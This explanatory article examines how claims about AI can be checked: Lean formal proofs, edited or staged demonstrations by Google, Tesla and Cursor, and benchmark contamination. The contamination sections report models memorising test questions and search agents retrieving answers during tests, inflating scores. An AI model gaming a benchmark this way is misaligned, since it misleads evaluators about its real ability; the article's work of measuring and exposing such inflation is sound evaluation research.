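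Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, but not always. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. To be sure what the formal statement means, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups in the list.

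He argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If the statement defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the statement would be false and could not be proved. This is a good argument against most slips, but it doesn't rule out a statement that is too weak. A list that mistakenly included an extra group would still contain every real one, so the weaker theorem would still be provable.

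In OpenAI's October release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state or prove the paper's main theorem. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is instead Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a result Buzzard calls impressive in its own right. OpenAI had nothing to retract, because it never said that the code proved the main theorems. Readers who take the presence of Lean code to mean that Lean checked the main theorem are assuming something OpenAI did not claim.

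### Correct theorems with unchecked papers

Even when the statement is right, the proof in the paper and the proof in the code may be different. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but they had deliberately given the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof, which therefore did not confirm the written argument.

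They found a more serious mismatch between paper and Lean code in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI released the paper and a Lean proof in September 2026. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a quantity using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite series. Another estimate in the paper differs from the Lean version in both form and method.

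Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper's written proof is wrong. They conclude that the paper still needs ordinary peer review because readers will learn from its lemmas and reuse them. If a reviewer found a mistake in a lemma, the paper would normally need only a correction.

The paper also proves that faithfully translating arbitrary mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given computer program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve. This limit applies to methods that must work for every possible text. Experts can still check a single theorem, and the paper shows that people can find mismatches in practice. When asked to look for discrepancies in the two passages, GPT-6 Astra reported them in a little over three minutes per passage, but confirming them by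 hand took much longer.

### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It says that every point where the function equals zero has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were both correct.

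The statement existed before the proof, so Alpöge could not choose a more convenient version. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, a peer-reviewed paper published 16 months earlier. The statement is only a few lines long and excludes the trivial zeros by writing them as −2(n + 1) for natural numbers n. The "+ 1" is needed because Lean's natural numbers start at zero, which is also what makes the careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem false.

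Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, posted a running log of the checks on the day of the release. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and the communities' announcement together cover every way a Lean proof can mislead.

| Possible fault | How the checkers ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The code proves a different statement | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement |
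| The proof has gaps or extra assumptions | It depends only on Lean's three standard axioms |
| Someone altered the library's definitions | All 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte |
| The kernel has a bug | Several independent checkers also accepted the proof, including two with formal proofs of their own reliability |
| Malicious code interferes with the check | The checkers read an exported file that cannot run any code |
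| One person makes a mistake or lies about the result | Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file |

Sutherland also logged the checks that did not go smoothly. The versions of con-leche and a related checker that came with Lean could not process one construction in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected it. A newer version of con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. Five of the 175,187 files hit another checker's time limit and passed when he raised it. He ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, where Alpöge works. That would be a reason for caution if his log were the only evidence, but he also posted the exported proof with instructions. Anyone whose computer has about 100 GB of memory can repeat the main check without trusting him or Anthropic.

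The check gives mathematicians certainty that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but little idea why. Nobody is going to read the proof's 17 million lines, and the Lean and Mathlib communities said they looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas. Nobody doubted that the proof was new, because an earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not have sat unnoticed in a journal for decades, as a proof of an obscure Erdős problem can.

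Most AI-written theorems are not checked this way. The communities took their tests from Buzzard's post, published eight days before Alpöge's release. In it, he warned that nobody had yet run the tests on many of OpenAI's October papers, although he had no reason to think that any would fail. Some checks need powerful hardware as well as time. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

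## Were the demonstrations real?

Anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the check on the Riemann hypothesis, but people who watch a demonstration of an AI system usually can't rerun what they saw. They see an edited film or a short stage presentation, and they assume that events happened as shown, that the system had not seen the task before, that nobody was helping it, and that the presenter described the result accurately. Google, Tesla and the coding company Cursor have each presented a demonstration in which at least one of these assumptions was wrong.

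### A conversation made from still images

On 6 December 2023 Google published a video in which its new AI model, Gemini, appears to watch a person draw and hold up objects, and to answer spoken questions immediately. Google's staff had instead given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed questions, as the company confirmed to Bloomberg and then to the BBC. The video had 1.6 million views on YouTube by the time the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

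Google disclosed some of this from the start, stating in the video's description that it had sped up the responses. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), published the same day by Google's creative director, includes many of the prompts and shows how much help Gemini had. Given a picture of a fist on its own, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors only when given all three hand shapes together, with the typed words "Hint: it's a game."

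In another scene, Gemini appears to follow a ball hidden under one of three moving cups. The prompt in Chen's post gave the starting position in words ("empty, empty, ball") and included two worked examples of a swap, each with the new position written out. Gemini then had to work out from still images which two cups had changed places and update the list. That takes some reasoning, but much less perception than tracking a moving ball.

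Gemini also seems to invent a game in which players guess a country from a clue and point to it on a map. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Gemini invented the game after detailed instructions, while the BBC reported that it did not. Chen's post supports the BBC's account, because the prompt already contained the rules and examples of a right and a wrong guess. Gemini supplied a clue about kangaroos and koalas and judged where the finger was pointing.

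Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, defended the video by saying that the prompts and outputs were real but "shortened for brevity". Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called it "completely real" at a conference five days after the release, according to *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023). Brevity is a reasonable defence for cutting pauses, which only makes the model look faster, but not for cutting the rules of a game out of the request, which leads viewers to credit the model with ideas that came from Google's staff. Still, The Decoder (2023) thought Gemini had the underlying abilities such a conversation would need, so the video mostly exaggerated how independently and smoothly the model could use them.

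A similar dispute arose in February 2026 over the prompt behind a real AI-generated video. Ruairi Robinson posted a film-like clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting and wrote that it came from "a 2 line prompt" to Seedance 2, an AI video generator. Kotaku, a games news site, thought the claim was probably false. Viewers could judge the choreography and lighting for themselves, but they could not determine from the clip what Robinson had given the model.

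### A drive along a mapped route

In October 2016 Tesla released a nearly four-minute film in which a car leaves a driveway, stops at red lights, joins a highway, drops its passenger at an office and parks. The film opened with a written claim that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself, according to CBS News' *Tesla engineer says company faked "full autopilot" video*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that there was "no human input at all".

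The New York Times reported in 2021, citing anonymous sources, that Tesla had mapped the route in advance and crashed a car during the filming. Ashok Elluswamy, the director of software for Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, confirmed this under oath in July 2022. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report published by KSL, draws on the transcript. Elluswamy said that the car used 3D mapping to follow a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. He also said that drivers had to take control during test runs, and that a car trying to park itself hit a fence in Tesla's car park. He answered "It does not" when asked whether the film showed what a production car could do at the time.

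Reuters described the film as staged, but the quoted testimony does not establish that anyone touched the wheel in the footage Tesla published. The interventions Elluswamy described happened in test runs. Musk's "no human input" could be true of the published drive and still mislead, because viewers did not know about the failed runs or the preparation. A car that can follow one mapped road may fail on another, and customers who bought a Tesla that month could not get the same performance even on this road.

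Internal emails show that Musk knew about some of the preparation. He oversaw the film and dictated its opening text, according to The Star's *Musk oversaw video that exaggerated Tesla's self-driving capabilities* (2023). Carscoops, a car news site, quotes him telling the team that "it is fine to hardcode some of it", meaning engineers could give the car some fixed instructions instead of having it work everything out. He also wrote that he would tell the world what the car *would* be able to do, not what it could do on delivery, but the text he dictated was in the present tense.

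Tesla, Musk and Elluswamy did not respond to Reuters's request for comment. In the deposition, Elluswamy defended the film as a portrayal of "what was possible to build into the system". Tesla also told customers on its website that its driver-assistance features did not make a car autonomous, but the film was still there in January 2023, more than six years after its release.

### People behind the robots

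A robot can repeat movements that someone programmed in advance, choose its own actions, or follow a person who controls it remotely. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post based on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, calls these pre-programmed, autonomous and teleoperated control. The three can look identical to a spectator, and one robot can combine them.

Tesla showed its Optimus robots at a company event near Los Angeles in October 2024. Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video" and that the robots would walk among them and serve drinks, according to PC Gamer. The robots did both, and chatted with guests. But The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) cited unnamed people familiar with the event, who said that employees elsewhere oversaw many of the interactions. They also said that the robots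 used AI to walk without outside control.

One guest, the technology commentator Robert Scoble, had posted much the same account on the night, including what an engineer had told him about the walking. The company did not advertise the remote control, but whoever was speaking through at least one robot admitted to being "assisted by a human", according to Fortune (2025). Tesla did not immediately respond to questions about the event. The evidence consists of unnamed sources, a guest's account and that admission. None of it is as strong as Elluswamy's testimony, but it is consistent. Tesla still deserves some credit, because getting a group of robots to walk safely through a crowd is hard. The bartending is evidence that the hands and motors worked under human control, but it is little evidence of whether AI could have done the job.

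In October 2025, Musk replied to a posted clip of Optimus practising martial arts, saying the movements were "AI, not tele-operated", but nobody can confirm that from the clip.

Many robot makers do not tell viewers whether a person is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a little-known AI news site, looked at ten videos from robot makers on 28 October 2026. Three videos, all from the company Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous. One had partial labels, five had none, and the site could not check the last because it had no captions. A missing label is not evidence that a person was secretly controlling the robot, and a label is only the maker's own claim, but the five unlabelled videos gave viewers no statement about autonomy to test.

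Remote control is a normal way to collect data for training robots and need not involve deception. That same month, a humanoid robot from the car company Faraday Future met visitors in a New York park while a person controlled it remotely and developers gathered data, according to IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026). Readers of that article would not think the robot was acting autonomously. Some makers have done more than hide an operator. In June 2026, the presenters of a supposed robot of the future soon had to explain that it was a person in a stretchy suit, according to *Pokazali "robota" przyszłości. Bardzo szybko musieli się tłumaczyć* (2026) from the Polish technology site Spider's Web. The site compared the presentation to one Tesla gave five years earlier.

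### A browser that would not compile

Cursor makes a program in which AI agents write code. In January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, announced on X, "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor." He said that the browser had three million lines of code and that its rendering engine, which turns a web page's code into a picture, was written from scratch. He also wrote that the browser "kind of works". The post drew more than six million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

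The work behind the post was a substantial experiment. In a post quoted in Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Cursor engineer Wilson Lin wrote that hundreds of agents worked on one project at the same time. Some agents planned and divided the work, others wrote the code, and at the end of each cycle a "judge" agent decided whether the project was finished. Truell's description was less clear. He wrote that "it ran uninterrupted for one week", which sounds as though the browser stayed up for a week. Goldman's article applies the phrase to the agents, though in its headline they build and run a browser for a week.

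Unlike Google and Tesla, Cursor had made the underlying work public, so outsiders could examine it. A program like this one must be compiled, or translated into machine instructions, before a computer can run it, and compiling fails if the code contains certain errors. A programmer tried to compile the browser, could not, and published the result on 16 January as emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026). Cursor's announcement had not identified a working version, explained how to build one or offered a demonstration that others could repeat. BestHub's *Can AI Agents Really Build a Functional Web Browser?*, a summary of the tests, reports 34 errors in one attempt and adds that none of the latest 100 saved versions compiled cleanly.

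Those failures are strong evidence about the code the public could download that day, but they don't prove that the browser never ran. Cursor may have had a working private copy or found an earlier version that compiled. Truell had also hedged by saying it "kind of works". Still, six million people saw a claim that Cursor had built a browser, and a browser that doesn't compile can't open a page. Jason Gorman, who runs a software consultancy, went much further, calling the project proof that AI agents scale up to produce broken software, according to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*.

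A counterexample disproved Gorman's conclusion within the month. On 27 January, Willison (2026) described a basic browser engine that one engineer had built with a single agent in three days. The engine had 20,000 lines of code, less than a hundredth of Cursor's total, and displayed Willison's website correctly apart from a missing image. Cursor's critics were right about the code they tested, but they would have been wrong to infer that AI could not build a working browser engine. The comparison also suggests that Cursor's three million lines were a poor measure of achievement.

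### When the law does the checking

Courts can force a company to hand over its emails and make an engineer answer questions under oath, which bloggers who test public code cannot do. Elluswamy's testimony came from a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla crashed in 2018 with Autopilot on. The family's lawyer asked about the film because it might have shaped what drivers expected of the system. He later told Reuters that showing it without a disclaimer was "obviously misleading", which is one side's view and not a court's finding.

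The US Department of Justice had opened a criminal investigation into Tesla's self-driving claims in 2021, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles was examining whether the company had engaged in false advertising. Both inquiries were still open when *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?* (Carpenter, 2023) reviewed them in January 2023. An open investigation shows only that officials thought the claims were worth examining.

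Prosecutors went further in the case of Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete online purchases with AI. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice charged its founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors allege that Saniger raised more than $40 million partly through what he told investors about the company's AI, while workers in the Philippines and Romania handled the orders. The government also says Nate later built bots that completed some of the purchases alongside the human teams. The allegation is therefore that Saniger misled investors about who or what was doing the work, not that the app never automated anything.

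The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US investment regulator, filed a parallel civil case, according to DigitalMoneyBox's *Feds, SEC charge app maker with fraud*. Saniger pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges in December 2025 and was released on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The charges remain allegations unless a court convicts him or he changes his plea.

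Nate's hidden workers and Tesla's remote operators played similar technical roles, since both did work that others attributed to AI. But a fraud prosecution depends on what someone told investors and whether he meant to deceive them. A misleading demonstration can therefore be legal, and an acquittal would not show that an app had worked as advertised.

### What an honest demonstration establishes

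An unedited, accurately described demonstration with no hidden human help shows that the system did the task at least once, but not how often it fails. Chen admitted that in the cup game, Gemini sometimes lost track of the ball if the player swapped two empty cups. In TechNews' *人型機器人影片爆紅背後的迷思* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, says that a humanoid robot that dances in a video may not be able to do useful work reliably in a real setting.

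How much a film of a successful demonstration shows depends on how many attempts went unpublished. If a robot succeeds at a task one time in ten and its makers film 20 independent attempts, they have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one success to publish. With a robot that succeeds nine times in ten, they are almost certain to get one. The bad robot is therefore nearly as likely as the good one to yield such a film, so watching it should hardly change anyone's opinion of which robot it shows.

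A live demonstration is better evidence if the makers announce it beforehand and allow only one attempt, because the good robot is then nine times as likely to succeed as the bad one. On 2 December 2026 the Korean newspaper Electronic Times reported a live demonstration of "Groktimus", a system that plays computer games and combines Tesla's robot vision with the Grok AI model. According to *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026), foreign media said the technology still needed verification, which does not mean they found that the event was staged. Even after a flawless live attempt, the success rate remains very uncertain, because a system that works only one time in 20 will sometimes succeed in a single attempt. Ten successes in ten announced attempts would be far more informative, because a system would need a success rate of about 74% to have even a 5% chance of that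 result.

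## How much do leaked test questions inflate benchmark scores?

Unlike a filmed demonstration, a benchmark tests a system on hundreds of tasks and counts its failures. But the score is a good guide to performance on new tasks only if the system has not already seen the answers. Such prior exposure, called contamination, helped GPT-4 get its perfect score on the MIT questions. Estimates of how much contamination adds to the scores of released models range from a fraction of a percentage point to about 16 points. The amount depends on both how good the model is and how many questions leaked.

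### How the answers reach a model

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, which also contains many benchmarks, often with their answers. The simplest leak is a test question that appears word for word in the training text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found such a leak in Olmo 3. One of the model's training datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. Outsiders could find this error only because the team publishes its training data. The team has since fixed it.

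Training text can also leak a test question without repeating its wording. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 260 GB of Olmo's training text for "semantic duplicates", passages that set the same task as a test question or supply the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark of competition problems. But their definition is broad. One MBPP match is a function that flattens a nested list. Any large collection of Python code probably contains such a function, so a model that learned from it may simply have learned to program.

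Developers can also train a model on new questions written to resemble a test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies leaks by the safeguard they defeat, calls this "distributional" contamination. Keeping the test secret does not prevent it, because the model learns the test's usual patterns without seeing its questions. Secrecy also fails when test writers base their questions on public documents, which the model may have memorised.

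Finally, an agent with web access can look up answers during the test, and sometimes the task itself contains the answer. Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 fixes that a GPT-4 agent had produced for SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. In 32.67% of cases, the bug report given to the agent contained the complete solution, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026).

Scientists who train their own models ran into a related problem earlier. In their work, "leakage" means that information about the test cases gets into training, for example when one patient's scans are in both the training set and the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected reviews of machine-learning papers from many fields. Reviewers had found leakage or related faults in all 62 radiology papers they examined, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and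 11 of 58 in software engineering. These are not estimates for science as a whole, because reviewers may have picked fields where they already suspected trouble.

### A formula for the inflation

Suppose a share c of the test questions has leaked. The AI answers the leaked questions correctly at a rate m and the unseen ones at a rate p. Then:

observed score = c·m + (1 − c)·p

If 30% of the questions leaked, and the AI gets 95% of those and 50% of the rest right, its score is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 63.5%. It would have scored 50% on a clean test, so the leak added 13.5 points. In general, the inflation is c·(m − p), where c is the share of questions that leaked, m is the AI's accuracy on those questions, and p is its accuracy on the rest. The inflation shrinks as p rises, so an AI that could answer 90% of unseen questions would gain only 1.5 points from the same leak.

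Anyone who knows c and m can rearrange the formula to recover the clean score: p = (observed score − c·m) / (1 − c). Here that is (0.635 − 0.285) / 0.7 = 0.5. But outsiders can usually only guess c. A guess of 20% gives a p of 56%, while a guess of 40% gives 42.5%.

The formula assumes that leaked and unseen questions are equally hard, which they probably aren't. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear in training text, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and circulate them less widely. Spiesberger and colleagues also found duplicates more often for the easier CodeForces problems. Suppose the AI could have solved 70% of the leaked questions without having seen them and solves 41.4% of the others, so that its clean score is still 50%. Its observed score is then 57.5%, inflated by 7.5 points. But the rearranged formula gives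 p = 41.4%, and someone who took that for the clean score would put the inflation at 16 points.

Leaked questions can also raise scores on questions that didn't leak. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models on 10,000 examples each, including 500 disguised versions of questions from one half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without the disguised questions. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the model trained without them got worse during training. Still, a developer who trains on half of a benchmark can't treat the other half as a clean test.

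The value of m is not always close to 100% either. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports training a small Qwen model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%, so in this case adding far more clean data raised scores more than adding three copies of the benchmarks did.

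### How researchers look for leaks

The most direct way to find leaked questions is to search the training text for strings of words that also occur in the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words when it checked GPT-3's tests. The search requires access to the training text, and it misses reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues took the duplicates they had found and applied the filters that several developers have described. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates.

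A tester who cannot see a model's training text can compare its scores on questions from before and after its training cut-off, the date at which its training data end. A higher score on the older questions suggests a leak, unless the newer ones are harder. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports a test of coding agents on recent bugs. The best agent fixed 22.96% of bugs from the software projects used in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects. The best agents of the time scored over 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of older SWE-bench tasks. Leaks, difficulty or both could explain the large gap between old and recent bugs. Because the bugs in both new sets are recent, the four-point gap between those sets points to familiarity with the projects rather than leaked answers.

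Comparing older and newer models on the same questions is no easier. Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried this with 12 models and 11 benchmarks in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. For nine benchmarks, no model was old enough to serve as a clean comparison. A larger collection of 69 models included a few old ones, but these were so much weaker than the rest that the estimated effect of exposure on one benchmark was positive or negative depending on the method of averaging.

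A better way to measure the inflation is to write new questions that match the old ones, though this is expensive and the match is never exact. In *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on those questions and 74% on new ones. Before that training, it had already scored about 10 points lower on the new questions, so memorisation accounts for only about 16 points of the 26-point gap.

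Test authors can also put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then exclude any document that contains it from their training data, and a model that reproduces the string has almost certainly trained on one of the files. But someone who copies a question into a forum post may not copy the canary with it, so a model that can't reproduce the string may still have learned the answers.

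Another approach is to reword each question and see whether the score falls. Xiao and Cheng tested this method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the test questions scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the new wording, after adjusting for a clean model's scores on each. The adjustment is necessary because rewording can make a question harder. On HellaSwag, a benchmark where models choose the most plausible ending to a passage, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions. The method also failed completely to detect models trained on the reworded versions.

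Finally, a tester can give a model the first words of a question and see whether it supplies the rest. A correct completion doesn't prove that the model has seen the question, because some text is easy to guess. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a variant in which three leading models had to fill in a missing part of a question. They succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks, but they still completed some of the new ones, perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern. The test also misses models that learned from a paraphrase and can't recite the original.

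### Fresh problems in school mathematics

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the top models scored over 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that the problems had leaked. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from AI.

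The new problems closely matched those in GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Others solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models whose training data predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets. If anything, the new problems were slightly easier, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a lower score on them.

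The worst models lost about eight points on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no gap. Their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve its problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. The formula also supports it, since a model that can solve 95% of unseen problems can't gain more than five points even if the whole test leaks. A small gap is therefore good evidence that a score is about right, though it is weak evidence that the test never leaked.

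A model can show a large gap and still be able to do the mathematics. Phi-2 scored six points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Proof of a leak establishes that c is above zero, but researchers have to measure the model's ability, p, separately.

Leaks were probably not the only reason for the gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was modest. One of the models with the largest gaps assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had used artificial data to train a second model that graded its steps, and this grading may have passed on the right reasoning without the questions. Other developers may have trained on similar problems or released whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues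 kept their own problems private but promised to release them by June 2025. After a release, the problems could end up in the training data of any later model.

### Random rewards that seemed to teach mathematics

Contamination can also mislead researchers about why a model improved. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards some of a model's answers to many problems, and training makes similar answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved on standard mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. The same training did little for Meta's Llama models.

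Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had memorised the tests. They gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without the full question. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. Neither model completed any problems from a newer set. Given the first 80% of each newer problem, each model completed 5%, which gives an idea of how often an ending can be guessed.

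Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data, and repeated the reinforcement learning on those. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers soon ruined it. They argue that training with random rewards tends to strengthen the answer a model is already most likely to give, which for a memorised problem is usually the right one.

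Besides being new, the new problems differ from those in MATH-500 because they are long calculations rather than problems stated in words. Part of the original improvement also came from Qwen learning the expected answer format. The completion test is still strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, regardless of how it did on the arithmetic. Qwen was also better than Llama at the new problems, which it had never seen. With correct rewards, it surpassed the best of the 16 attempts it had made at each problem before training, while Llama did not.

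### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard test of AI programming. It has 500 tasks, each based on a report of a bug or a missing feature in one of 12 public Python projects. An agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its change passes a set of hidden tests. Many developers train their models on these projects, including the fixes.

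In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Some of the hidden tests reject correct solutions, and models had trained on some of the answers. OpenAI first noticed signs of this training when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting. A programmer who knew the project's release notes might have known this too, so this example alone doesn't prove that the model had memorised the task.

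OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or other details from memory for some tasks. The Gemini example is the most convincing because the model received only a task's identification number and returned the substance of the report and the exact fix. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks affected or estimate how many points the leaks added to scores.

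Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the software. They renamed its files and functions, reordered the code, rewrote the part near the bug and rephrased the bug report, without changing what the program did.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
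| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The figures for Gemini cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of a leak, which probably explains why its drop is the largest. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Leaked answers may not explain the whole drop, because a human expert on one of these projects would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it. Knowing a popular project well is useful at work, unlike knowing the fix to a particular test question.

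Chen and colleagues also checked whether the disguise simply made the tasks harder. On 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, the model solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their interpretation, but if the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, a difference that chance could hide. All four models still solved between a third and two-thirds of the disguised SWE-bench Verified tasks, so leaks cannot account for most of their success.

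OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its questioning had found fewer and milder leaks in it. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on the grounds that many tasks were faulty, not that they had leaked.

### Answers found during the test

An agent that searches the web can find test answers that were never in its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened on six medical benchmarks, mainly with Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch. The paper distinguished search results that merely pointed to a benchmark, pages that contained the question, and pages that contained both question and answer. Only pages with the answer consistently helped the agent.

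The worst affected benchmark was MedMCQA, which consists of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The agent found the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%, and got about 95% of those right. But it got about 85% of the others right, so by the formula the leaks added only about 2.5 points to its score of 87.3%. The true figure could be higher if the agent was more likely to find answers to hard questions because it searched longer for them.

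Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. That figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where the search results did not point to a benchmark (20.8%). Yet they detected leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points to the overall score. The rest of the gap may exist because the two groups of questions differ in difficulty.

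Google's Gemini Deep Research visited web pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so these leaks made little difference. Gemini may also have memorised some of MedQA in training, in which case the 97% score is too high as well.

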